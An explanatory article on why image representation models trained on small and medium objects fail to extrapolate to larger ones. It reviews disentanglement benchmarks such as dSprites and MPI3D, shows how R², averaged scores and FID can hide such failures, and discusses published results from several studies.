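# Extrapolation to unseen factor values in image representation learning: why models trained on small and medium objects fail on large ones

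## What does it mean for a factor to leave its training range?

Image representation learning trains models to turn a picture into a short list of numbers that other programs can use, describing properties such as what the object is, how large it is and where it is. These properties are called factors, and a factor leaves its training range when its value goes beyond every value in the training images. Extrapolation to unseen factor values means still getting the numbers right when this happens. For example, an engineer might train a neural network on thousands of small and medium white shapes on a black background, each labelled with its true size, until the network outputs the right size for all of them. The engineer then gives it a large shape, made by the same drawing program on the same background. The correct output is now larger than any the network had to produce in training.

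Counting a disc's pixels, dividing by π and taking the square root gives its radius, and this rule works as well at a radius of 25 pixels as at 10. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure discs this way in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, where they train image generators to draw them. A network trained on small and medium discs may have learned an equivalent rule, or one that gives the same answers over the training sizes but different answers beyond them. Tests on small and medium discs cannot distinguish these rules, so researchers test on large ones.

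### Images as the output of a rule

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, write the situation down in one line:

x = g(y)

A factor of variation, or factor, is one property that the maker of the images can set independently of the others, such as an object's size or horizontal position. The renderer g turns a list of factor values y into an image x. With five factors, y contains five numbers, while a 64 × 64 black-and-white image contains 4,096. The model f receives x and has to return y, so a perfect model is the inverse of the renderer, f = g⁻¹.

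An inverse exists only if g never maps two different lists of factors to the same image. Schott and colleagues assume this and also that g is smooth, so that a slight change in a factor changes the image only slightly. Not all real image sets meet the first assumption. A square turned by 90 degrees looks exactly like the unturned square, so no model can tell the two angles apart from the image. For that reason, Schott and colleagues also ran their experiments on a version of the images with rotations under 90 degrees.

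The same renderer produces the training and test images, and only the factor values y given to it differ. An ordinary evaluation draws y from one distribution, p(y), for both sets. Here the training values come from p_tr(y) and the test values from p_te(y), and no combination of factor values that can occur in training can occur in the test. Test images that the training distribution could not have produced are out of distribution. A factor's training range is the set of values it takes in the training images, and any other value is out of range.

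Picking images in this way can create a correlation between shape and size. The renderer can draw hearts of any size, but if the training set contains only small hearts, a model can use shape to predict size. The correlation comes purely from the selection, so a model that relies on it will predict the wrong size for a large heart.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same formal setup, with a noise term for small pixel-level variations. It requires the rules for generating and labelling images to stay the same from training to testing. In the paper's example, an image of a small blue cube tests a new combination only if small blue cubes have zero probability in training. The colours of the floor and wall do not count, because they are not part of the label.

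Even if a model does well on familiar images, learning the true inverse matters because the number of factor combinations grows quickly. Six factors with ten values each give a million combinations, and a seventh makes it ten million. Schott and colleagues argue that a model built on statistical regularities needs training data for most of those combinations, whereas a model that had captured how each factor changes the image should need far less.

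### Inside the model

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) defines a representation as a function φ that maps an image to a list of numbers. Most authors, and the sections below, use the word for the list itself. The encoder is the part of the model that computes the list, and a decoder maps the list back to an image. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) describes the classic arrangement, the auto-encoder, in which the encoder and decoder learn together to reproduce the input image as closely as possible. Some constraint must stop them from simply copying the pixels through, which would make the list useless.

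An encoder trained in this way is not given the true factors, so the numbers it outputs are unlabelled. To find out what they contain, Schott and colleagues freeze the encoder and train a small network, the readout, to predict the factors from the representation. The whole model f is the encoder followed by the readout. Other models in the same tests have no separate readout and learn to predict the factors directly from labelled images.

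In the generative picture, the encoder and readout together approximate g⁻¹, and a decoder approximates g. Researchers can therefore test extrapolation in either direction. Sethi and colleagues test the forward direction, g, with generators that must draw an object at a requested size.

Two more terms describe how a representation should react when the image changes. Let T be some change to the image, such as enlarging the object by a tenth. A representation is equivariant to T if its numbers change in a matching, predictable way:

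φ(Tx) ≈ M φ(x), with the same M for every image x.

Equivariance is sometimes called covariance. Lenc and Vedaldi add that M should be simple, for instance a linear map. Without that requirement, the definition would exclude very little, since some M exists for any representation that loses no information about the image. Invariance is the special case in which M leaves the representation unchanged. When an object grows by a tenth, the same model must increase its size output by a tenth and keep its shape output unchanged.

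### Four tests on one grid

Three shapes (square, ellipse, heart) and six sizes form a grid of 18 cells, with a row for each shape and a column for each size, smallest on the left. Each cell holds many images because the object's orientation and position also vary.

In a random split, the experimenter picks test images at random from the whole grid. Every cell keeps plenty of training images, so although each test image is new, the model has trained on others with the same size and shape.

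To test composition, the experimenter removes some combinations of factor values from the training set, such as all the large hearts. The training set still has large squares, large ellipses and small hearts, so every size and every shape occurs somewhere in training. The model is then tested on the combinations it hasn't seen.

An interpolation test removes a whole middle column, across all three rows, from the training set. No training image of any shape then has that size, although some are slightly smaller and others slightly larger. An extrapolation test removes the columns at the right-hand end, so the model is tested on sizes beyond one end of the training range. Sethi and colleagues, for example, train on discs with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels, on a canvas 64 pixels wide. A radius of 12.5 then tests interpolation, and a radius of 25 tests extrapolation.

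Interpolation and extrapolation both need a factor whose values have an order. Shape has none, since a heart does not lie between a square and an ellipse, so Schott and colleagues never hold out a shape. Angles have an order, but they wrap around. When Sethi and colleagues train on arrows pointing anywhere from 45 to 315 degrees, the held-out angles have trained angles on both sides, and none is more than 45 degrees from a trained one. This resembles interpolation in some ways, though they call it extrapolation. Size does not wrap around, so it is a cleaner test of extrapolation.

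With more than two factors, the grid has more than two dimensions, and a test image can be out of range in several of them at once. Composition also becomes a matter of degree. Camposampiero and colleagues grade it by how many factor values a test image shares with the closest training image, and an image that shares fewer values is further from the training data. At the far end of their scale is extrapolation, which they define as generalising to any unseen value. That definition would also include a missing column in the middle of the grid. Here, extrapolation means only values beyond the end of the training range.

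Interpolation and extrapolation also have an older, quite different definition. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) say that a new sample interpolates if it lies in the convex hull of the training samples, meaning that some weighted average of them reproduces it exactly. They show that this almost never happens for data with more than about 100 dimensions. For example, a black-and-white image with 4,096 pixels is a corner of a 4,096-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners. Every new image of this kind is therefore extrapolation when measured in pixels, even in a random split. This means the pixel definition cannot distinguish the four tests, which sort images by their factor values.

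### The four standard image sets

These tests need images whose factors are all known and that cover every combination of factor values, so that any block of combinations can be held out of training. Schott and colleagues use four datasets that meet this condition.

| Image set | Factors and number of values | Images |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, size 6, orientation 40, horizontal position 32, vertical position 32 | 737,280 |
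| Shapes3D | floor colour 10, wall colour 10, object colour 10, size 8, shape 4, viewing angle 15 | 480,000 |
| MPI3D | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints 40 each | 1,036,800 |
| CelebGlow | person 1,000, smile 6, hair blondness 6, age 6 | 216,000 |

dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017), in *dSprites*, released, contains flat white squares, ellipses and hearts on black. The six sizes are evenly spaced, and the largest is twice the smallest. Each combination occurs exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280), without noise. Its makers meant it as a check on disentangled representations, in which each factor has its own separate coordinate.

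Shapes3D (Burgess and Kim, 2018, *3D Shapes Dataset*) shows a single solid object in a coloured room. The object comes in eight sizes, the most of any of the four datasets. Three of the six factors are colours, which do not change the layout of the image, so a model can read the wall colour from one fixed spot.

To make MPI3D, Gondal, Wuthrich and colleagues (2019, *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*) photographed 3D-printed objects on a robot arm inside a closed, evenly lit box, covering every combination of arm position, object, background and camera. They also rendered two copies of the whole set, one realistic and one deliberately crude. MPI3D is the most realistic of the four datasets, but it has only two object sizes, about 45 and 65 millimetres across. Removing one would leave a single size to train on, so Schott and colleagues do not hold out size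 here. MPI3D can still be used to study extrapolation in the arm's position, the camera height and the colours, though colour is a doubtful case because the six object colours (red, green, blue, white, olive and brown) have code numbers but no natural order.

Schott and colleagues made CelebGlow to have factors less geometric than rotation and scaling, and it has no size factor. They started from Glow, an existing neural network that generates faces and has known directions in its internal space for smiling, age and blondness. From each of 1,000 random starting points, they took six steps along each direction, in all combinations, and saved the resulting faces at 64 × 64 pixels. The renderer g is therefore a trained network, and a "smile" value is a number of steps along the smiling direction, not a measurement of the mouth.

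Between them, only dSprites and Shapes3D can put the question about large objects directly, and both are computer drawings.

### Why blur and noise make a different test

Much of the research on robust vision changes something other than the factors. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applies 15 corruptions, at five strengths each, to test photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as pixelation. Networks are not supposed to be trained on these corruptions before the test. In the notation above, y stays the same and the renderer changes, so the model receives c(g(y)), where c is the corruption. Snow adds something to the image that a clean training set has no examples of, whereas a large heart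 only combines a shape and a size already present in small hearts and large squares.

The correct response also differs. The corruption benchmark requires only invariance, because a snowy dog is still a dog. Schott and colleagues point out that a model also needs equivariance if it reports an object's size and position along with its shape.

Whether a corruption is new depends on the training set. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found that LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, already contains noise, blur and compression faults much like those of the ImageNet benchmark. They had to invent six highly artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, to get something new for models trained on such data. The same difficulty applies to object size. In dSprites, an experimenter can remove the largest size and know that it is absent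 from the training set. Photographs from the web vary in many factors at once and carry no record of them, so nobody can readily say which sizes of which objects were in a web-trained model's training data.

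## Why does an ordinary test score miss the failure?

A random split puts every size into both the training set and the test set. The test score therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned the rule for size from one that has only memorised the sizes in the training set. Suppose an experimenter picks about a third of the 737,280 dSprites images at random for training. A typical test image has six close neighbours in the dataset, which show the same shape at the same size, one step away in horizontal position, vertical position or orientation. The chance that none of the six is in the training set is about 9%. A program that copied the size label of the most similar training image would usually be right, without any rule for measuring objects.

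Now suppose that the training images contain only the four smallest sizes. dSprites numbers its six sizes from 0 to 5, so these are sizes 0 to 3. Consider two models:

- Model A outputs the true size.
- Model B outputs the true size, but never more than 3.

The two models differ only on sizes 4 and 5, where model B answers 3. A random split of the whole dataset wouldn't reveal this failure either, because the training set would then include large objects and the model would learn to output 4 and 5. A near-perfect score on a random split shows that the network can learn all six sizes when it trains on all six, but not what it would do with a size it had never seen.

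### How Schott and colleagues hold values out

Schott and colleagues list, for each factor, the values that only test images may have. An image with even one listed value goes into the test set. For dSprites, the lists are:

| Factor | All values | Held out for interpolation | Held out for extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0–2 | none | none |
| Size | 0–5 | 1, 4 | 4, 5 |
| Orientation | 0–39 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27, 32, 37 | 32–39 |
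| Horizontal position | 0–31 | 2, 7, 11, 15, 20, 24, 29 | 25–31 |
| Vertical position | 0–31 | 2, 7, 11, 15, 20, 24, 29 | 25–31 |

An image stays in the extrapolation training set only if its size, orientation and both positions are all in range. The share of images that pass is

4/6 × 32/40 × 25/32 × 25/32 = 0.326,

or 240,000 images. The interpolation split removes the same number of values from each factor, so it leaves the same share. The main text of the paper agrees with this calculation, since it gives a training share of about 30% for every split. A table in the appendix lists 32.6% as the test share and 67.4% as the training share, so its two column headings appear to be swapped.

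The random split is a fair baseline because it also trains on about 30% of the images, so a lower score on another split can't be due to a smaller training set.

The composition split works the other way round, reserving some factor values for training images. For dSprites, these are orientations 0 to 3 and positions 0 to 2 on each axis. Any image with at least one of these values goes into the training set, and the rest go into the test set. The share of images in the training set is 1 − 36/40 × 29/32 × 29/32, or 26.1%.

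Every orientation and position occurs in training. For example, the training set includes objects at horizontal position 20 and vertical position 20 with orientation 0. The test images are new only because all three factors are away from their low values at once. Size and shape are not among these three factors, so the training set contains every shape at every size, including large hearts. The training set in the composition split for Shapes3D also contains every shape at every size. A good composition score on these datasets is therefore no evidence that a model can handle a new pairing of size and shape.

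### What R² does with large objects

Schott and colleagues score each factor j separately with R², the coefficient of determination:

R²ⱼ = 1 − MSEⱼ / σⱼ²

MSEⱼ is the mean squared error of the model's predictions for that factor on the test images, and σⱼ² is the factor's variance over the whole dataset. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always guesses the mean scores 0 on a test set that contains all values equally often.

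The six sizes in dSprites are equally common, so their mean is 2.5 and their variance is 2.92. On objects of size 4 and 5, model B predicts 3, so its errors are 1 and 2. Its mean squared error is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, which gives an R² of 1 − 2.5/2.92 = 0.14. A third model might instead predict the mean size in its training set, 1.5. Its errors would then be 2.5 and 3.5, giving a mean squared error of 9.25 and an R² of −2.17.

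The table below adds two more constant answers. The last column gives the R² for size on the full extrapolation test, assuming the model predicts familiar sizes perfectly.

| Answer for every large object | Mean squared error on sizes 4 and 5 | R² on sizes 4 and 5 | R² for size on the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 (midpoint of the large sizes) | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 3 (largest training size) | 2.5 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
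| 2.5 (mean of the whole dataset) | 4.25 | −0.46 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 (mean of the training set) | 9.25 | −2.17 | −0.57 |

Guessing the mean of the whole dataset scores −0.46 on large objects, not 0, because that mean is far from all of them. A score of 0 on large objects is therefore slightly better than this guess.

The first row shows that a high score can also be misleading. A model that predicts 4.5 for every large object can't distinguish size 4 from size 5, but it scores 0.91 because the formula divides by the variance of all six sizes. Many statistics packages divide instead by the variance of the test values, which is only 0.25 for sizes 4 and 5. With that version, predicting 4.5 would score 0 and model B would score −9. Using the same variance everywhere makes scores comparable between test sets, but it also makes high scores easier to get when the test covers a narrow range of values.

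Schott and colleagues also draw negative scores as 0 in their graphs and give the full values in an appendix. The third and fourth rows of the table would look the same if their scores on sizes 4 and 5 were graphed this way.

### How averages hide the failure

The full extrapolation test for dSprites contains 497,280 images. About half of them (251,520) have a familiar size and are in the test only because their orientation or position is out of range. This is why model B's score for size rises from 0.14 on large objects to 0.58 on the full test. If model B predicted the other four factors perfectly, its average R² over all five would be 0.92, even though it gave the wrong size for every large object.

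A low average is also hard to interpret, because two or more factors are out of range in 37% of the test images. If a model gets the position of a large heart wrong and that position is also new, the error could come from the size, the position or both.

Schott and colleagues therefore run a second evaluation on test images with exactly one out-of-range factor, and they score that factor separately from the others. In dSprites, 120,000 of these images are out of range in size. For a heart larger than any in training but at a familiar position, the size score measures extrapolation. The position score measures what the researchers call modularity, the ability to keep predicting the in-range factors correctly while another factor is out of range. In this evaluation, model B would score 0.14 for size and 1 for everything else, showing that it fails only on size. The models in the study also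 made most of their errors on the out-of-range factor.

Separate in-range and out-of-range scores for each factor are also useful outside this benchmark. A single score for "objects in new conditions" can go up because a test contains more familiar sizes, even if the model's handling of large objects has not changed.

### Grading new combinations with one training run

The dSprites composition split is easy because each test image differs from some training image in only one factor. In November 2025, Camposampiero and colleagues proposed varying the difficulty by setting c, the minimum number of factor values that a test image must share with its closest training image.

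To build a split, they first choose a threshold for each factor and treat values at or above it as high. Training images may have at most c high values, and all other images go into the test set. For dSprites they use four factors: shape, size and the two positions. They leave out orientation because it is ambiguous for some shapes. The levels are then:

- **c = 0:** no training image has any high value. This is extrapolation, and the held-out values include sizes 4 and 5.
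- **c = 1:** a large object can occur in training, but only if its shape and both positions are low.
- **c = 2:** a large object can also have one other high value, such as a position far to the right.
- **c = 3:** the training set lacks only the images in which all four factors are high.

The thresholds also change from level to level, so that each level excludes a roughly similar amount of data. Camposampiero and colleagues place the composition test of Schott and colleagues at the easy end of this scale. Other studies had used c = 1, so two papers could both report "compositional generalisation" on tests of very different difficulty.

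The older strict test took one pair of factors at a time and trained a new model for each pair. Five factors make ten pairs, so every network needs ten training runs. The new method tests all the factors together and needs one run for each network at a chosen c. To check the new method, Camposampiero and colleagues ran both, training more than 5,000 models in total. Accuracy was 11.6 percentage points lower on average with the new method, which removes more of the training data, but much the same types of network performed best.

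Their tests covered six datasets and most of the common kinds of image network, including convolutional networks such as ResNet and DenseNet and transformers such as Swin. They also tested a design with a completely separate network for each factor, which they call explicitly disentangled. The score is exact-match accuracy, the percentage of images for which the model gets every factor right. These are some of the results on dSprites:

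| Network | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 24.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.0% | 56.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Swin-Base | 0.0% | 37.7% | 94.9% | 60.4% |
| Separate network per factor | 0.0% | 61.3% | 99.6% | 97.2% |

Every network in this table scored at least 99.9% at every level on ordinary validation images, which came from the same combinations as the training images. A second check used one whole combination from the training region that had been held back from training, and all four networks scored 100% on it. An engineer with only these two checks would have had no reason to prefer one network over another or to expect trouble at c = 0.

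Accuracy mostly rises with c, but Swin-Base did worse at c = 3 than at c = 2. Similarity to the training images therefore isn't the only thing that affects accuracy.

The zeros at c = 0 are weaker evidence about extrapolation than they seem. These networks choose from a fixed list of answers for each factor, and every test image at c = 0 has at least one value that was never the right answer in training, so the networks have learned to avoid it. Exact-match scoring also gives no credit for a near miss, so answering 3 for an object of size 4 counts the same as answering 0. The networks in the benchmark of Schott and colleagues output a number for each factor, so they could in principle produce a 4 without having seen one in training, and R² would be higher for closer answers. Their regression test is therefore more informative about large objects.

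The results on new combinations don't have this weakness, since every answer was correct for some training images. In one of the pairwise tests, which is close to the large-heart example, Camposampiero and colleagues removed about 10% of the shape-size combinations from dSprites and had the networks predict only those two factors. Most of the ordinary networks scored 100% on validation images and 0% on the missing combinations. The separate-network design averaged 84% on those combinations.

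Longer training didn't fix the problem. The ability to combine factors did not appear even after a ResNet-101 had trained on selected pairs of them for up to 240 times as many steps.

Ordinary validation scores were also a poor guide to when to stop training. In the pairwise tests, the version of a model with the best validation score was on average about 9 percentage points less accurate on new combinations than the most accurate version from the same run. Choosing the version by its accuracy on a held-out combination did no better.

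Camposampiero and colleagues then built a smaller alternative to separate networks, the Attribute Invariant Network. It has a separate first layer for each factor, followed by one shared network. Errors in predicting colour can change the colour layer and the shared network, but not the layer reserved for size. Applied to a ResNet-18, this design raised accuracy at c = 1 by an average of 23.4 percentage points. On I-RAVEN, a set of simple shapes taken from visual reasoning puzzles, accuracy rose from 11% to 66%, compared with 76% for fully separate networks. The design adds 6% to 16% more parameters, while separate networks add 300% to 600%.

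Neither design helped with unseen values. In a version of MPI3D with some wrong labels and two unlabelled factors, both again scored 0% at c = 0. The scoring problem applies here too, so we can't tell from this result whether the designs would help a model that outputs size as a number.

### Scores for whole sets of generated images

Image generators have their own version of the problem. Researchers often judge them with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of reference images. An image classifier called Inception first turns every image into a list of features. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give the formula:

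FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(Σᵣ^½ Σ_g Σᵣ^½)^½)

Here μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the reference and generated images, and Σᵣ and Σ_g are their covariance matrices, which describe how the features spread and vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

The FID formula doesn't include what the user asked the generator to draw. For example, a generator of discs with radii from 5 to 20 pixels could draw a radius of 20 when asked for 5, 19 when asked for 6, and so on. If a tester asks for every radius equally often, the generated set can match the reference set perfectly and the FID can be 0, although every disc is the wrong size. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that FID scores datasets and can't show whether a particular image has the right content.

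FID can also miss differences between the sets themselves. It replaces each set's feature distribution with a bell-shaped one, so it detects only differences in the average or the covariance (*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, 2026).

A change in FID may have little to do with the quality of individual images. Lee and Kim compared the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image generator, with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. When they let the generator take more steps to produce each image, a separate score for individual images improved but FID got worse. They split FID into contributions from different directions in the feature space, and about two thirds of the increase lay along one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to simple pictures of a single subject. With more steps, the generated set had moved further from the clutter typical of COCO. This kind of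 breakdown helps explain an FID score, but it still compares sets of images and doesn't check whether each image matches its prompt.

Calculating FID separately for familiar and unseen combinations is a partial improvement. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) reports such scores for generated faces, but notes that they don't measure whether a model combined the attributes correctly. The paper also reports a more direct test, which generates 100 faces for an unseen combination of three attributes and finds the real photograph most similar to each. For DiT, a widely used type of image generator, that photograph had the requested combination for only 27 of the faces. With eight possible combinations, chance would give about 12 or 13 matches if all were equally common.

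The lookup still relies on another neural network to identify similar faces. Simple shapes don't require one, and Sethi and colleagues measure the size of each generated disc directly from its pixels.

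## What happened when seventeen learning methods were tested?

Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models with 17 learning methods, and no method kept its random-split accuracy across the new combinations, missing values and out-of-range values. The loss ranged from almost nothing on some splits to more than three quarters of the score on others. Both the models and the way the benchmark numbers its factors contribute to this variation.

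### The methods and their training

The methods fall into three families, according to what they receive in training besides the images.

| Family | Training signal | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | images only | β-VAE |
| Weakly supervised | pairs of related images | Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE, PCL |
| Fully supervised | images with their true factor values | MLP, CNN, CoordConv, SetEncoder, RotEQ, RotEQ-big, spatial transformer, ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet |
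| Fully supervised, pretrained | the same, after training on ImageNet photographs | ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DenseNet |

β-VAE is a variational auto-encoder, which turns each image into a spread of plausible codes instead of a single one. An extra penalty, weighted by β, pushes the coordinates of the code towards independence, in the hope that each will come to hold one factor. The weakly supervised methods pursue the same goal with pairs of images. Ada-GVAE trains on two images that share some factors and forces the matching coordinates to agree. SlowVAE uses pairs that resemble neighbouring video frames, in which most factors change little. PCL learns to tell such pairs from pairs matched at random.

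β-VAE and the weakly supervised methods needed a readout, which received the encoder's ten output numbers and learned from labelled images in the same training split.

The supervised networks differ in their built-in assumptions about images. The MLP connects every pixel to its first layer, and its design ignores image layout. The CNN applies the same small filters everywhere, so moving an object also moves its features. CoordConv also receives each pixel's coordinates, and SetEncoder processes each pixel separately, together with its coordinates, before averaging the results. RotEQ repeats its filters at eight orientations, and RotEQ-big is a wider version of it. The spatial transformer can shift, turn or resize the image before predicting the factor values. No method in the list is designed to guarantee equivariance to size, as RotEQ is for rotation.

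The supervised networks trained for 500,000 steps of 64 images each, minimising the mean squared error, with three random seeds per network. A seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. On dSprites this is more than 130 passes through the 240,000 training images of the extrapolation split, so too little training is unlikely to explain the results. The pretrained networks trained for 50,000 steps, with all their weights free to change. Training only a new last layer gave consistently worse results. The unsupervised and weakly supervised methods used ten seeds for each setting of their main parameter.

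### Scores on the four splits

These results from Schott and colleagues show the range. The scores are R² averaged over all factors and multiplied by 100.

| Network and images | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, MPI3D photographs | 100.0 | 26.3 | 29.4 | 22.0 |
| ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21k, MPI3D photographs | 99.8 | 23.8 | 43.6 | 54.1 |
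| ResNet-50, Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 62.8 |
| Plain CNN, dSprites | 82.3 | 33.1 | 83.1 | 57.7 |

On the robot-arm photographs, ResNet-50 scores perfectly on the random split but loses at least 70 points on each of the other splits. On Shapes3D, the same architecture loses nothing on new combinations and almost nothing on missing middle values. Only extrapolation lowers its score noticeably. These results fit Schott and colleagues' finding that performance generally fell as the images became more realistic.

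Schott and colleagues suggest that Shapes3D is easier because a network can read its three colours from fixed positions, whereas in MPI3D it must find the tip of the arm before it can read the object's colour. Changing a colour also changes the values of the same few pixels, while moving the arm changes which pixels matter. Filling in a missing colour between two familiar ones may therefore need only roughly linear interpolation between two known answers. Schott and colleagues did not test this hypothesis separately.

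The composition scores are surprisingly low, given that Camposampiero and colleagues place this test at the easy end of their scale. In the MPI3D version, the two joints of the arm are the only factors that appear in new combinations. The average covers seven factors. If ResNet-50 still predicts the other five perfectly, a score of 26.3 requires an average R² of about −1.6 for the two joints:

(5 − 1.58 − 1.58) / 7 = 0.263.

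Each joint has 40 positions across half a turn, so an R² of −1.58 corresponds to a typical error of 18 or 19 positions, or more than 80 degrees. Guessing the middle position every time would be much more accurate. Either the network makes very large errors on the joints, or the new combinations also make its other predictions less accurate.

The composition split contains a correlation that could produce errors this large. In the dSprites version, objects with both positions above 2 always have orientation 0 to 3 in training and 4 to 39 in the test. If a network learned this rule and answered 1.5 for the orientation of every test object, its R² for orientation would be −2.8, and its average R² would be only 0.24 even with perfect answers for the other four factors. One badly wrong factor could therefore explain the CNN's 33.1, although the average does not show whether this happened.

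This also explains how a composition score can be lower than an extrapolation score on the same dataset. Every image in the dSprites composition test has a new combination of the same three factors. In the extrapolation test, most images have only one factor out of range, so a network that predicts the other factors correctly keeps most of its average score. The two scores therefore can't be used to compare the difficulty of composition and extrapolation.

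Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs, more than doubled the extrapolation score on MPI3D, from 22.0 to 54.1. Exposure to so many objects and viewpoints may have helped. But the composition score fell slightly, from 26.3 to 23.8, so the network did not learn to read the two joints independently.

### Symmetry, tuning and augmentation

No network could be expected to reach 100 on the dSprites random split, so the CNN's 82.3 does not show that the network is weak. An image of a square is consistent with four orientations spread around the circle, and an image of an ellipse with two. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the possible orientations.

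With that answer, R² for orientation is about 0.06 for squares, 0.25 for ellipses and 1 for hearts. The mean is 0.44, which limits the average over all five factors to about 0.89. An extremely precise network could slightly exceed this limit because the 40 stored angles do not line up exactly with quarter turns. The CNN's score of 82.3 out of 100 is close to the limit.

Symmetry also distorts the out-of-range scores. The extrapolation split holds out orientations 32 to 39, but a square at orientation 35 looks almost exactly like one at about 25, which is in the training set. The network is therefore likely to predict an orientation from the training range, which counts as a failure to extrapolate.

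When the tests used only rotations under 90 degrees, most models scored close to 100 on interpolation, but scores still dropped clearly on composition and extrapolation. This suggests that on dSprites the models can fill gaps between familiar values but fail on new combinations and on values outside the training range.

Schott and colleagues tuned the networks' training settings, but this did not close the gap to the random split, which makes poorly chosen settings a less likely explanation. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, did not close the gap either. It was unlikely to teach the networks a rule for size unless it changed the label along with the image. For example, enlarging a dSprites heart of size 3 by an eighth gives a heart of size 4, and if the label stays at 3, the extra image teaches the network the wrong answer.

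### One factor out of range at a time

In the extrapolation tests on all the datasets, when exactly one factor was out of range, models scored far below the random-split level on that factor. Their scores for the other factors stayed close to the random-split level but varied much more from model to model. Interpolation gave the same pattern on dSprites and MPI3D, but on Shapes3D models scored nearly as well on the held-out factor as on the random split.

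Schott and colleagues call the models fairly modular for this reason. The finding rules out the simple explanation that an unfamiliar image disrupts the whole representation. A network that gives the wrong size for a large heart usually still gives the right position, so it has located the heart and separated it from the background. The error lies in how it converts what it has found into a number for size.

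These tests never put more than one factor out of range, whereas 37% of the images in the full dSprites extrapolation test have two or more. A model that predicts position accurately with one unfamiliar factor may not do so with three. The composition tests give reason for doubt, because the average score drops sharply there even though each individual value is familiar.

Modularity is also less useful when an engineer doesn't know which factor has changed. The network outputs five numbers for a dSprites image without indicating which of them is unreliable, so the engineer has no reason to trust one over another. If the engineer knows that only size has changed, they can still trust the positions.

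### What "towards the mean" can mean

Schott and colleagues also looked at the wrong answers themselves. Different architectures tended to make similar errors on the out-of-range factor, including those with quite different built-in assumptions. To describe the errors, the researchers compared how far the prediction and the truth each lie from the mean:

r = |f(x)ⱼ − ȳⱼ| / |yⱼ − ȳⱼ|

Here f(x)ⱼ is the predicted value of factor j, yⱼ is its true value and ȳⱼ is the factor's mean in training. r is 1 when the prediction is correct and 0 when the model predicts the mean. Most values of r fell between 0 and 1, which Schott and colleagues describe as extrapolation "towards the mean". They conclude that models tend to predict values from the training range.

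The ratio doesn't show that a network gives an average answer when the object is too large, though the phrase suggests this. On dSprites, the training sizes are 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.5. The table gives r for several ways of answering when the true size is 4 or 5.

| Answer | r at size 4 | r at size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The true size | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Halfway between 3 and the true size | 0.80 | 0.71 |
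| 3, the largest training size | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1.5, the training mean | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0, the smallest training size | 0.60 | 0.43 |

A model stuck at size 3 predicts the most extreme size it learned, not the mean, yet its r is between 0 and 1. The model in the second row predicts beyond its training range, but not far enough, and its r is also below 1. So an r between 0 and 1 does not show that a model's predictions returned to the mean, or even that they stayed within the training range.

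The last row shows that r can be the same for two faults that an engineer would regard as very different. A model that predicts the smallest size for a huge heart gets exactly the same r as one that predicts the largest, because the formula uses absolute distances and both predictions are equally far from the mean.

Getting stuck at the edge of the training range also gives different ratios for different factors. The training range for horizontal position is 0 to 24, with a mean of 12. A model stuck at 24 would have r = 0.92 for an object at position 25 and 0.63 at position 31. For size, the same behaviour gives 0.60 and 0.43. A higher ratio for position than for size therefore need not mean that the model extrapolates position better.

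What the ratio does establish is that the models mostly didn't overshoot. Their answers were usually closer to the training mean than the truth was. To find out whether they stick at the edge, one can measure from the edge instead:

s = (prediction − edge) / (truth − edge)

A correct answer gives s = 1, predicting the edge of the training range gives 0, and predicting a value inside the range gives a negative number. For a true size of 4, answering 1.5 gives −1.5 and answering 0 gives −3, so s separates cases that r does not distinguish. A plot of predicted size against true size would show the same differences without a formula.

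A network whose predictions stop at size 3 may be measuring the object correctly but be unable to output larger values. A network that predicts 1.5 for every large object has stopped using the size information in the image. R² clearly separates these two cases on dSprites, as long as negative scores are reported unchanged.

### How much of the benchmark concerns large objects?

The study's abstract gives large objects as its example of extrapolation, but most of the study's scores measure something else. Only the dSprites and Shapes3D tests hold out size, so ResNet-50's 22.0 on the robot-arm photographs, the most dramatic extrapolation score in the table above, does not show how well the model handles large objects.

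The range of sizes in dSprites is also narrow. On the scale that Matthey and colleagues use, which runs from 0.5 to 1, the largest training size is 0.8 and the held-out sizes are 0.9 and 1. The "large" test objects are only 12.5% and 25% larger than the largest training objects, which makes failure on them notable. Tests on dSprites can't show how errors grow when an object is two or three times the familiar size.

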